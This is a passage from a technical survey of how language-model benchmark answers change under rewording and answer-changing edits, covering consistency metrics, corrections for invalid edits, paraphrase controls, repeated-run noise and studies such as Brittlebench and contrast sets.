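A model can have higher accuracy and joint consistency than another but lower relative consistency. In an example by Johnson and Marasović, also with 100 pairs, one model has 65% accuracy and 45% joint consistency, and another has 75% and 55%. The second is the better model to use, but its relative consistency is 37%, compared with 93% for the first. If errors were independent, joint consistency would be about 42% for the first model and 56% for the second, so only the first model's is higher than independent errors would produce.

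Relative consistency, calculated from published contrast-set results, was about 0% for one model and 98% for another, although their joint consistency was almost the same (17.3% and 17.6%). The first model had the higher accuracy, 55% against 40%, but its right answers were spread over more pairs. About 93% of its pairs contained at least one right answer, compared with about 63% for the second.

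The formula assumes that all questions are equally hard, as Johnson and Marasović acknowledge. Suppose half the pairs are so easy that a model always gets both questions right, and it gets each question in the other half right 60% of the time, independently. Its accuracy is 80% and its expected joint consistency is (100% + 36%) / 2 = 68%. The table lists a relative consistency of 99.7% for 68%, even though the model's answers to the two questions in a pair are related only through the questions' shared difficulty.

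Relative consistency also depends on the number of pairs. At 80% accuracy, a joint consistency of 66% gives a relative consistency of 94% with 100 pairs but more than 99.9% with 1,000. Like a significance test, relative consistency measures how unlikely a result would be if the errors were placed at random, not how large the improvement is.

### Combining the two tests in one score

A simple way to combine invariance and sensitivity is to subtract the flip rate on equivalent pairs from the flip rate on answer-changing pairs. We illustrate this score with some of the artificial models from earlier, assuming that every edit is valid. The guessing model here picks one of two answers at random.

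| Model | Flip rate, equivalent pairs | Flip rate, answer-changing pairs | Score | Joint consistency, answer-changing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| Echo | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 0 | 25% |
| Renaming | 0% | 100% | 100 | 0% |
| Correct | 0% | 100% | 100 | 100% |

Any model that flips equally often on both kinds of pair scores zero. This includes the constant model, which never changes its output, and the echo model, which always does. The DistilBERT classifier that never flipped on synonyms and flipped on 28.5% of the inserted negations would score 28.5.

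The score does not measure whether the new answer is right, so the renaming model scores 100 even though it gets every answer wrong. A tester who knows the correct answers can catch this by also reporting joint consistency, as in the last column.

A single score also doesn't show which of the two tests the model did poorly on. A model that changes its answer on 60% of answer-changing pairs and 0% of equivalent pairs scores 60, and so does one that changes its answer on 95% and 35%.

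The comparison is fair only if the two kinds of edit are otherwise similar. If the answer-changing edits replace more words, a model that reacts to any change in wording will change its output more often on them and get a positive score without responding to meaning.

### Correcting for invalid edits

We assumed in the table that every edit does what the tester intended. But some edits in an invariance test accidentally change the correct answer, and a good model should then change its answer too. If we know how often this happens, we can estimate the flip rate on the valid edits alone.

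Suppose a model flips on 12% of the pairs in an invariance test. A manual check suggests that 15% of the edits changed the correct answer, and that the model flips on 60% of those. The observed rate is a weighted average, where v is the flip rate on valid edits:

0.12 = 0.85 × v + 0.15 × 0.60

Three quarters of the flips in this test come from invalid edits (0.09 of the 0.12 flip rate), so v = (0.12 − 0.09) / 0.85, or about 3.5%.

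The result depends heavily on the two assumed rates. The table shows v for the same observed flip rate of 12%:

| Share of invalid edits | Flip rate on them: 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10.5% | 9.5% | 8.4% |
| 10% | 8.9% | 6.7% | 4.4% |
| 15% | 7.1% | 3.5% | 0% |
| 20% | 5.0% | 0% | Impossible |

The last entry is impossible because the invalid edits alone would produce a flip rate of 16%, more than the 12% observed.

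Published validity rates vary too much between edits and definitions to supply a standard value, so the tester has to check a sample from the test itself. A small sample leaves a lot of uncertainty. If 15 out of 100 checked edits are invalid, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 23%. With a 60% flip rate on invalid edits, an invalid share of 9% gives a corrected rate of about 7%, while a share of 20% or more would account for all the observed flips. If the tester has checked every pair, they can drop the invalid ones instead of correcting the rate.

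In a sensitivity test, an edit is invalid if it was supposed to change the correct answer but didn't. A good model rarely flips its answer on invalid edits, so including them makes it look less sensitive than it is. Suppose a model flips on 80% of all pairs, 15% of the edits are invalid, and it flips on 5% of those. Its flip rate on valid edits is then (0.80 − 0.0075) / 0.85, or about 93%.

Here the share of invalid edits matters more than the flip rate on them. If the model flips on 20% of the invalid edits instead of 5%, the result falls from 93% to 91%. If the flip rate stays at 5%, the result is 84% when 5% of the edits are invalid and 99% when 20% are.

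Invalid edits in either test usually lower the combined score of a good model. The observed score in these two examples is 80 − 12 = 68, and the corrected score is about 93 − 3.5, or roughly 90.

We can also correct the score directly if we assume that the model's flip rate depends only on whether the correct answer changed, and not on which test the pair came from. Let i be the share of invalid edits in the invariance test and j the share in the sensitivity test. The observed score then equals the true score times (1 − i − j). With i = 10% and j = 5%, an observed score of 68 corresponds to a true score of 68 / 0.85 = 80.

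However, if 15% of the edits in both tests are invalid, the same assumption implies an impossible flip rate of −2.6% on valid rewordings. The assumption likely fails partly because edits that accidentally change the correct answer are often subtler than deliberate ones, so a model responds to fewer of them.

### Comparing an edit with a paraphrase

Even if every edit is valid, a flip rate does not show which part of the edit made the model change its answer. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with 919 medical questions that ask for a diagnosis that doesn't depend on the patient's gender. Swapping the gender, for example by changing "he" to "she", changed the meaning but not the correct diagnosis. An 8-billion-parameter model based on DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of the questions.

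This result alone doesn't show gender bias, because the model also flipped on 14.1% of questions when Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 paraphrase one sentence of each question instead. The difference between the two rates is about seven questions and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). A larger model with 70 billion parameters flipped on 7.4% of the gender swaps and 6.0% of the paraphrases. Gender did seem to matter here, since the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but it was only 1.4 percentage points.

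For a fair comparison, the paraphrases should change about as much text as the edit they are compared with. In a separate test, Yang and colleagues paraphrased 100 patient descriptions and asked Llama 3.1 8B whether each patient could manage at home. The flip rate rose from 6% when the paraphrases changed 5% of the tokens (the words and word pieces a model reads) to 14% when they changed 60%.

The researchers therefore gave GPT-5.2 up to 50 attempts to write a paraphrase that changed the same share of tokens as each edit, to within half a percentage point. If every attempt failed, they normally kept the closest one that did not change a larger share of tokens than the edit. The paraphrases met the half-point target for 98% of the gender edits, but for only about a fifth of the edits that changed more than 20% of the tokens.

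They used this method to repeat part of MedPerturb, an earlier study that reported that gender and writing style influenced models' medical decisions. They tested four edits: swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding expressions of uncertainty, and adding colourful language. Two Llama 3.1 models answered three yes-or-no questions about each of 100 patients, and the researchers compared the edits with matched paraphrases on five measures, for a total of 120 tests (4 edits × 2 models × 3 questions × 5 measures).

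Only five tests were significant after correcting for the number of tests, and none involved gender. All five involved colourful language and the smaller model, and they covered two of the three questions. In one of them, the share of pairs on which the model changed its answer was 17 percentage points higher than with paraphrases. Some paraphrases changed much less text than the colourful edits they were compared with, which would exaggerate the effect. But the mismatch was small for most descriptions, and Yang and colleagues do not expect it to explain the result.

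A method that finds so few effects might be unable to find any. As a positive control, the researchers swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The two models changed their answers on 87% and 96% of the pairs, far more than with paraphrases, and all five measures detected the difference. As a negative control, they made the patient one year older and asked the same question. On the smaller model, four of the five measures showed no significant effect, and the fifth showed a barely significant one (p = 0.046).

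The positive control shows that the method can detect a huge effect, but not that 100 patients are enough to detect a small one. Flip rates are especially likely to miss small effects here because they don't count changes in probability that leave the answer the same. On one question, the smaller model answered yes for 99 of the 100 original descriptions, so its answers rarely changed. In simulations, measures that compare probabilities detected effects that flip rates missed.

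Flip rates also don't show which way answers change. Suppose 15 out of 100 answers change after a paraphrase, eight from "treat" to "don't treat" and seven the other way. Suppose a gender swap also changes 15 answers, but all from "treat" to "don't treat". The flip rates are equal, although only the gender swap has a systematic effect.

Yang and colleagues show how to test for the direction of a model's shift, using 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses. Swapping the person's gender flipped Qwen3-32B's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. But changing a man to a woman consistently made "nurse" more likely, lowering the log-odds of "professor" (the logarithm of its odds) by about half a unit. The shift was highly significant but usually too small to change the answer.

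They re-examined DiscrimEval, a set of 70 hypothetical decisions about people, without using this directional test. Changing the person from white to Black moved Llama 3.1 70B's answers towards yes by an average of one unit of log-odds, but no change of race, gender or age had a significantly different effect from a paraphrase. This comparison measured how far the outputs moved, so it does not rule out that race moved them more consistently in one direction.

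Yang and colleagues also warn that some paraphrases may have changed the meaning, which would raise the flip rate for paraphrases and make a real effect of gender harder to detect. For example, if 5% of the paraphrases in the first experiment changed the correct diagnosis and the smaller model flipped on 60% of those, its flip rate on the other paraphrases would be (0.141 − 0.03) / 0.95, or about 11.7%. The gap between paraphrases and gender swaps would then be 3.2 points instead of 0.8.

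### Asking the same question twice

Some flips are unrelated to the edit, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) cites studies in which this happened even under greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most likely next token. A tester can measure this variation with the identity edit described earlier, which leaves the input unchanged.

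Ok and colleagues did this with three recent models from OpenAI, comparing two runs with the same order of options and two runs with different orders:

| Model | Answers that differed, same order | Answers that differed, new order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 16.8% | 21.0% |

Only GPT-6 Luna changed its answer significantly more often when the order changed.

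*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes this random variation in the answers from the uncertainty that comes from testing on a limited set of questions. A tester can measure the random variation by drawing new answers to the same questions, and reduce it by averaging over several draws. Repeating the same questions does not reduce the uncertainty from the limited set, but comparing two conditions on the same questions can reduce it, because differences in difficulty between questions then partly cancel out.

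*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tests language models that judge other models' outputs by subtracting the disagreement between repeated runs from the disagreement between wordings. Each of 25 judges assessed 880 items four times, twice with each of two instructions that asked for the same decision. The paper compares how often a judge agreed with itself across the two instructions with how often it did so when the instruction stayed the same.

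The subtraction can make a noisy judge look less sensitive to wording than it is. Suppose a judge chooses between yes and no, and rewording reverses its preferred verdict on 10% of the items. If it always gives its preferred verdict, it agrees with itself 100% of the time on the same wording and 90% of the time across wordings, a loss of 10 points.

Now suppose the model gives its preferred verdict only 75% of the time, and rewording still reverses that preference on 10% of items. Two runs with the same wording agree with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5%. On items where the preference reverses, runs with different wordings agree with probability 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 37.5%. Overall agreement across wordings is 0.9 × 62.5% + 0.1 × 37.5% = 60%, only 2.5 points lower than agreement between runs with the same wording.

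Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore do not interpret the difference if a judge agrees with itself less than 90% of the time on the same prompt. They saw the problem when they ran one judge both directly and inside an agent program. The program made the judge much less consistent with itself, and its measured sensitivity to wording fell.

Repeating a prompt controls for how much the answers vary when the text stays the same, while paraphrasing it also controls for the model's reaction to harmless changes in the text. When Yang and colleagues repeated MedPerturb with ten answers to each prompt, 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model differed significantly from random variation. Twelve of these 14 did not differ significantly from paraphrases on any of the five measures. Some of that gap may be due to the different measures and tests used in the two comparisons.

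### Failing to find a difference does not show equivalence

A test can fail to find a difference because there is none, or because it has too little data. We can't determine which from the p-value of 0.27 comparing gender swaps with paraphrases. Working backwards from it with a normal approximation gives a 90% confidence interval for the difference of about −1 to 3 percentage points. The data are therefore compatible with no extra effect of gender, but also with an excess of 2 or 3 points.

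To show that two conditions are equivalent, a tester first has to decide how large a difference would still be negligible. The tester then runs two one-sided tests, one to reject a difference at or below the lower limit and the other to reject a difference at or above the upper limit. The tester can conclude that the true difference lies within the limits only if both tests succeed. The gender experiment would meet this standard with limits of ±4 points but not with limits of ±2 points.

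Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review*, ran equivalence tests on reviews by GPT-4o, an older model, of 508 papers accepted at an AI conference. Adding typing errors and disorganised text to the papers left the soundness scores equivalent, as it should have. Removing important details about the methods also left them equivalent, which is a failure of sensitivity. Whether equivalent scores count for or against a model therefore depends on whether the edit should have changed them.

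The limits in this study were wide. Soundness scores run from 1 to 4, and Li and colleagues treated an average change of less than 0.5 as negligible. If 40% of the papers had lost a full point and the rest had kept their scores, the average would have dropped by 0.4, still within the limits. Opposite changes also cancel out in an average score, as they do in an accuracy drop. To show that a model's individual answers are stable, the tester has to set a limit on the flip rate itself.

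## What happens when only the wording changes

Brittlebench is one of the broadest recent tests of rewording. For the October 2026 version, Romanou and colleagues tested two commercial models from 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and six open models from 2024 and 2025, three from Meta's Llama family and three from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The main results come from six sets of multiple-choice questions. The best known is MMLU, which has exam questions on 57 subjects. The others (ARC, GPQA, TruthfulQA, MathQA and LogiQA) cover science, common misconceptions, mathematics and logic.

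The researchers applied 15 edits of four types. Some damage words, for example with typing errors. Others pad the text with five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end, add material such as a persona, or paraphrase the question. The table lists the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the prompt contained no solved examples:

| Edit | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
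|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 78.6% | 74.0% | 43.5% |
| Typing errors | −4.3 | −9.3 | −9.3 |
| Deleted function words | −4.6 | −8.3 | −6.2 |
| Spaces around punctuation | −0.2 | −3.7 | −1.1 |
| Quotation marks at both ends | −1.9 | −0.8 | −21.6 |
| Added persona | −1.0 | −4.0 | −14.8 |
| Paraphrase with new words | −0.1 | −4.8 | +2.7 |
| Paraphrase with new syntax | −0.4 | −5.7 | +1.8 |
| Free paraphrase | +0.1 | −4.6 | +3.2 |

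The headline drop of about 21 percentage points is for Llama 3.1 8B, which lost half its accuracy to quotation marks when the prompt contained no solved examples. With solved examples in the prompt, the same edit lowered Qwen3 8B's accuracy even more, by 27 points.

Claude Opus 4.5 lost over four points to typing errors and almost nothing to paraphrases. The typing errors were severe, since each word had a 50% chance of being misspelled. GPT-5 lost about five points to paraphrases and more to typing errors. It ran with minimal reasoning and lost 3.7 points even to spaces around punctuation, so that loss on paraphrases may not be specific to paraphrasing. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues note that a language model may make questions easier by standardising their language.

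Edits can also spoil an output even when the task stays clear. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, damaging words in the prompt cut Qwen3 32B's score from 37% to 1%. Models copied the damage into their programs, writing "numbe r" for "number", so the programs no longer ran.

Applying one edit to one benchmark changed the ranking of the six open models 63% of the time, counting any swap between two models as a change. For paraphrases, the average rank correlation between the original and new rankings was 0.84 to 0.89, where 1 means the order stayed the same. With six models, swapping two neighbours gives 0.94 and swapping two separate pairs of neighbours gives 0.89, so paraphrases typically moved only a few models by one place. Quotation marks changed the order more, with a correlation of 0.67.

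Few published tests of rewording cover models from the second half of 2026. The closest evidence is the experiment described earlier on reordering answer options. GPT-6.1 Sol changed no more answers when the order changed than when it saw the same order twice.

### Dividing the variation between questions and wording

A model's results on a benchmark vary partly because some questions are harder than others, and partly because the model gets some wordings of a question right and others wrong. Romanou and colleagues separate the two with a standard formula. Let Y be 1 if an answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, let D be the question, and let P be the edit. Then

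Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)]

The first term measures how much the share of versions the model gets right varies between questions. The second term is the average variation within a question, which is p(1 − p) for a question where the model gets a share p of the versions right. The "brittleness score" is the second term divided by the total, after summing each over the benchmarks.

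Suppose a model has an accuracy of 80%, so the total variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If it gets the same 80% of questions right in every version, its brittleness is zero. If instead it gets half the questions right in every version and each of the others right in 60% of versions, the average variance within a question is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.12. Its brittleness is then 0.12 / 0.16 = 75%, although its accuracy is still 80%.

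Brittleness accounted for roughly half of the variance for most of the open models and over a quarter for the two commercial ones. A harsher set of edits would raise these shares. A high share does not imply a large drop in accuracy, because gains and losses within a question both add to the variance.

The score is an upper bound on the effect of wording because Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once. With repeated runs R, the formula has three terms:

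Var(Y) = Var_D(E_{P,R}[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(E_R[Y | D, P])] + E_{D,P}[Var_R(Y | D, P)]

The last term is the variation between runs of the same text. With only one run per version, it cannot be separated from the second term, so it counts towards wording. If a model ignores wording but answers each question correctly on a random half of its attempts, wording contributes nothing to the variance, yet the two-term formula would attribute nearly all of it to wording.

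### When a synonym removes a technical term

In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. On MMLU, replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.72 percentage points on average, while changing the syntax lowered it by 1.64. They conclude that models rely more on surface word patterns than on abstract linguistic competence.

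The paper's printed example casts doubt on this conclusion. The original question is which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others, and the correct option is "Hierarchy of needs". The edit changes that option to "Ladder of necessities" and rewords the other options too, turning "Expectancy-value" into "Anticipation-benefit".

"Hierarchy of needs" is the name of Maslow's theory and a fixed phrase, like "bachelor of arts". If a question calls it a "ladder of necessities" instead, a person who knows the theory could probably still guess the answer, but the question now tests whether they can recognise the theory under another name.

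Llama 3.3 70B made the substitutions. Its prompt told it to preserve technical terms, which it failed to do here, and to list every replacement in a fixed format. As a further safeguard for the syntactic edits, a grammar parser first checked which changes a sentence allowed. Kostić and colleagues do not report having people check whether either kind of edit preserved the meaning.

We can estimate how common such damage would have to be to explain the whole drop. Suppose a model answers 80% of the original questions correctly, but has to guess among four options when an edit destroys a key term. Its accuracy on the damaged questions would fall by 55 points, to 25%, so damaging 14% of all questions would produce the 7.7-point drop. If accuracy on the damaged questions fell only to 50%, 26% of all questions would have to be damaged.

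Neither share is implausible. In the study of machine-written rewordings described earlier, people rejected 23% of one model's synonym edits and 38% of another's, including 9% and 20% of all edits, respectively, for changing the meaning. Kostić and colleagues' program reworded the four answer options as well as the question, which gave it more chances to damage a term.

Two comparisons support this explanation. Synonym substitution lowered Llama 3.3 70B's MMLU score by 9.3 points, but in Brittlebench, where GPT-4o paraphrased the questions with new words, the model lost an average of only 0.8 points across MMLU and five other benchmarks. The gap between synonym and syntax changes also nearly disappeared on SQuAD, where the model has to find an answer in a passage and the program had to leave that answer unchanged. Synonyms lowered the average F1 score by 3.4 points and syntax changes lowered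 it by 2.7. Neither comparison isolates the effect of technical terms, because the tasks and the editing programs also differed.

### Do larger models depend more on wording?

Larger models lost more accuracy to synonyms on MMLU, with a correlation of 0.84 between the drop and the logarithm of model size. Kostić and colleagues take this as evidence that scale can make models more fragile. But a model that doesn't know what the hierarchy of needs is cannot lose the answer when someone renames it. Dividing each drop by the model's accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing allows for this:

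| Model | Original accuracy | Drop from synonyms | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 38.8% | 2.7 | 20% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 57.2% | 5.7 | 18% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 71.2% | 8.7 | 19% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.5% | 9.5 | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 8.1 | 21% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.4% | 9.3 | 17% |
| Qwen3 4B | 66.0% | 9.7 | 24% |
| Qwen3 235B | 85.5% | 9.4 | 16% |

The four Gemma models lost almost the same share, and the larger Llama and Qwen models lost a lower share than the smaller ones. We would expect roughly this result if the edits had made the same fifth of the questions unanswerable for every model, or if every model depended on the exact wording for about a fifth of the questions it had answered correctly. Asking human experts to answer the edited questions would help decide between these explanations.

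On SQuAD and on AMEGA, a set of open questions about medical cases, larger models tended to lose less than smaller ones.

Models may also recognise benchmark questions that they saw in training, in which case rewording removes an unfair advantage. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, suggest this after testing 34 models, mostly from 2024, on five paraphrases of each question. Models gave more than one answer to 15–30% of the questions, and most scored lower on the paraphrases. Accuracy tended to fall more often on older benchmarks, which are more likely to be in the models' training data, but this trend comes from only six benchmarks and was not statistically significant.

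The same data seem to contain real examples of the constant model. Five of the weakest models had identical scores on five of the six benchmarks and differed by at most a point on the sixth, as if they chose the same option every time. This may partly explain why Lunardi and colleagues found that, among smaller models, the more consistent ones were less accurate.

### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring?

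*Flaw or Artifact?* argues that much reported sensitivity comes from the way researchers score answers. One common method counts the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its choice, without using a written answer. If rewording the prompt leads the model to phrase its answer differently, those probabilities may no longer reflect the answer it would write.

The study tested models from 2024 and 2025 on six benchmarks, using 12 templates that varied the instructions and answer format but not the questions. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 9B ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under probability scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When Gemini 2.0 Flash graded the written answers against the correct one instead, the standard deviation fell to half a point.

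The table gives the average rank correlation between model rankings under different templates. The last column covers 50 questions per benchmark, answered by one model and marked by people.

| Benchmark | Rank correlation, simple scoring | Rank correlation, model as judge | Questions with the same mark under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenBookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
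| GPQA | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |

On MATH, the simple method, a program that recognises equivalent mathematical expressions, gave rankings as stable as those of the language model judge. A language model is therefore not always necessary for grading if the program accepts every correct form of an answer.

The study provides strong evidence that poor scoring can exaggerate changes in accuracy and rankings, but weaker evidence that templates matter little for individual answers. Across all six benchmarks, people gave the same mark under every template for 73% of the questions, which the researchers cite in support of that claim. For the other 27%, at least one template changed whether the answer was right, and automated scoring cannot be the cause because people did the marking.

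Bellibatlu and colleagues respond that a model acting as judge may also be sensitive to wording. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) asked two OpenAI models which of two responses was better, using two instructions with the same meaning. GPT-4o mini chose the same response under both instructions for eight of ten questions, and GPT-4.1 mini did so for seven. Ten questions is a very small sample, and choosing the better response is harder than comparing an answer with a known solution. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, replacing Gemini with GPT-4o mini as the judge barely changed the scores on ARC-Challenge.

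The scoring method probably affects some of Brittlebench's largest drops in accuracy. The scoring program accepts an answer to a multiple-choice question only if the model puts the letter inside a special tag. When the prompt contained solved examples and quotation marks, Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.7%, far below chance, most likely because many of its outputs contained no answer the program could read. If so, the model failed to follow the format, which matters in practice but does not show that it misunderstood the questions.

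A similar issue may affect the results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In Brittlebench, padding the problems lowered Qwen3 32B's score from 65% to 20%. But the model solved 94% of a sample in another 2026 study, so it can probably solve many of the unedited problems that it failed under Brittlebench's setup.

### Changed answers under stricter checks

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid both bad scoring and bad paraphrases. They tested 13 models, the newest of which were GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 from 2025, on questions that require a written answer. Each paraphrase had to pass a language model's check and an entailment test in both directions. Human reviewers checked about 1,250 pairs and judged that 92–98% asked exactly the same thing, depending on the dataset.

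GPT-4.1 solved 94.0% of the GSM8K problems in their original wording and 89.7% on average over all wordings. Its most frequent answer across the wordings of each problem was correct 93.6% of the time. The other twelve models also lost between 3 and 6 points on average. Such similar losses would make sense if about one paraphrase in twenty had damaged the problem, a rate within the range found by the human check. Faghih and colleagues report that stricter validation did not change their conclusions.

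They also found that for up to 23% of questions, the most common result across the wordings differed from the result for the original. Some of these changes were between giving a wrong answer and declining to answer. For example, the reported rate for GPT-3.5 on one set of factual questions is 21.8%, but at most 15.9% of the questions could have changed between right and not right, because the model got 9.1% right in the original wording and 6.8% right when scored by its most common result.

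Vision models also change their answers while their accuracy stays stable. In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026), four systems that answer questions about microscope slides changed 8–23% of their answers when the questions were paraphrased, with no detectable change in accuracy.

Worst-case scores, which count a problem as solved only if the model solves every version of it, make the instability look much larger. *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on an average of about 20 rewordings per problem. Phi-4, a Microsoft model from 2024, solved 93% of GSM8K problems in the original wording, 99% in at least one wording, and only 38% in every wording. Even rare errors lower a worst-case score sharply when there are many versions. A model that independently gets each of 21 versions right 95% of the time would get all of them right for only about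 34% of problems (0.95²¹ ≈ 0.34).

Mistakes in the edits add up in the same way. If 2% of rewordings are invalid, about a third of problems with 20 rewordings contain at least one invalid version. In the paper's main example, a problem about the thickness of four books is reworded as a series of questions, and Phi-4 replies that it has too little information. The printed excerpt contains none of the measurements, and if the full version lacked them too, Phi-4 was right. Thakur and colleagues used language models to validate the rewordings and mark the answers, and acknowledge that they did not measure how often these models agreed with people. When they used other models for these roles, the average share of problems whose answers went from right to wrong fell from 46% to as low as 34%.

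### Where in the network the answers diverge

A few studies look inside models to find where a harmless edit starts to have an effect. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) studied three small models from 2023 and 2024. They made 677 pairs of GSM8K problems by changing either people's names or the format of numbers, for example by replacing "$5" with "5 dollars". They call a pair flipped if the model solved the original but not the edited version.

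A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which updates a list of numbers for every token. The researchers first used the logit lens, which converts the numbers at each layer into a prediction of the next token, and recorded the first layer at which the predictions for the original and edited problems differed. They then used activation patching, in which they ran the model on the edited problem but replaced some of the numbers at one layer with those from its run on the original. If this restores the right answer, the copied numbers contained the information the model needed.

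| Model | Pairs flipped | First differing layer: flipped pairs | First differing layer: other pairs | Failures that patching fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (32 layers) | 45% | 9.1 | 11.6 | 3 of 60 |
| Llama 3 8B (32 layers) | 34% | 13.0 | 14.7 | 43 of 60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B (28 layers) | 29% | 17.2 | 19.5 | 0 of 60 |

Predictions diverged earlier in flipped pairs in all three models. Patching a single layer fixed most of Llama's failures but almost none of Qwen's or Mistral's, so Han and colleagues describe Llama's failures as localised and the other two models' as spread through the network. They then tried to repair the models, for example by adding a constant correction to the internal numbers. The best repairs fixed 12% of Llama's failures, 7% of Qwen's and 5% of Mistral's. Llama being the easiest to repair fits their account, but with only three models there is a one in three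 chance of that happening by coincidence.

The flip rates are surprisingly high. Qwen2.5 7B flipped on 40% of the pairs with a new number format, so it solved at most 60% of the edited problems. Faghih and colleagues found that the same model solved 85% on average when they paraphrased entire GSM8K problems. It would be strange if changing a number's format, such as by writing "5 dollars", did more harm than rewording the whole problem. The scoring program looked for the answer after a special marker, so some of the flips may be answers it failed to extract. Any such errors among the 60 failures per model would also distort the internal analysis.

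*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) reports a test in which Llama 3.2 3B, a model from 2024, counted repeated items under five wordings of the instruction. The correct answer was 10, but the model answered 14 once, 8 twice and 10 twice. The logit lens, which here read a prediction from the numbers entering layer 26, gave 10 under both the original wording and a "how many" wording. The model's final answer was 14 under the original wording and 10 under the "how many" wording, so the logit lens missed whatever difference between the two wordings led to different answers.

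Other researchers look for internal features that change when an answer flips. *PSF-Med* (2026) examined 158 flips by MedGemma 4B, a medical model from Google, on questions about chest X-rays. One feature at layer 17 was consistently among those that changed most. This doesn't show that the feature caused the flips, because features can also change when the answer stays the same. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) searched for damaging edits and found that replacing one word with a synonym could reduce the overlap between the 20 most active features before and after the edit by 73% at the most affected layer. To link a feature to flips, researchers would have to show that it changes more in paraphrases that flip the answer than in paraphrases that change the wording just as much but don't flip it, and that restoring the feature's original value restores the answer.

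## What happens when the right answer changes

A model that ignores the question passes any test in which only the wording changes, so testers also need edits that make a different answer correct. These edits are hard to automate, because a program would usually have to be able to do the task already to work out the new answer. Gardner and colleagues therefore wrote their contrast sets by hand in 2020, for ten existing test sets. In most cases, the writers had created the original test. They changed each text as little as possible, to keep any superficial cues it contained, and did not look at a model's answers while writing. For most of the tests, each edit took one to three minutes.

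One of the ten tests covers parsing, or working out which words in a sentence belong together. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the last four words belong to "talks". In the edited version, "They demanded talks with great urgency", the last three words belong to "demanded". Both versions start the same way, so a parser has to use the end of the sentence to get both right.

The table lists percentage scores on five of the ten tests, each for a model that was among the best at the time. The last column shows joint consistency, which here includes the original text.

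| Task | Original texts | Edited texts | Joint consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Does an argument support a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| Is a sentence true of two photographs? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| Questions that need counting, sorting or arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Which word does a phrase belong to? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

Much of the fall in joint consistency occurs because the chances of getting each sentence right multiply. The photograph test has about two edits for each original, so independent errors would give a joint consistency of about 28%, close to the actual 30%. Only the parser's joint consistency, 17.3%, is far below what independent errors would give, about 30%. The parser got exactly one sentence right in roughly 76% of the pairs (64.7 + 46.0 − 2 × 17.3). Since there were only two plausible choices, it chose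 the same word both times in those pairs.

The edited texts could also be harder than the originals. Gardner and colleagues checked this on four of the tests by having team members answer questions that others had written. People scored 0.4 points lower on the edited film reviews and 1.2 lower on the edited arguments, but 6.8 lower on a reading test where the model dropped 15.1. They did not check the test with counting and arithmetic, where some edits deliberately added steps. Even there, the added steps were not the main difficulty, because the model scored 67.5 on those questions and only 47.3 on questions where the order of events had changed.

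### Training on edited reviews

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowdworkers to make similar edits for training as well as testing. The workers turned positive film reviews into negative ones and vice versa, keeping each text coherent and changing only what was necessary. The original and edited texts together form counterfactually augmented data. Each revised review took about five minutes and cost 65 cents.

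The researchers trained several classifiers on the reviews. One of them, a support vector machine, only looks at which words a review contains and how often. The table gives accuracy in percent for this classifier and for BERT:

| Training reviews | Word classifier: originals | Word classifier: edited | BERT: originals | BERT: edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,400 originals | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
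| 1,700 edited | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| 1,700 originals and their edited versions | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |

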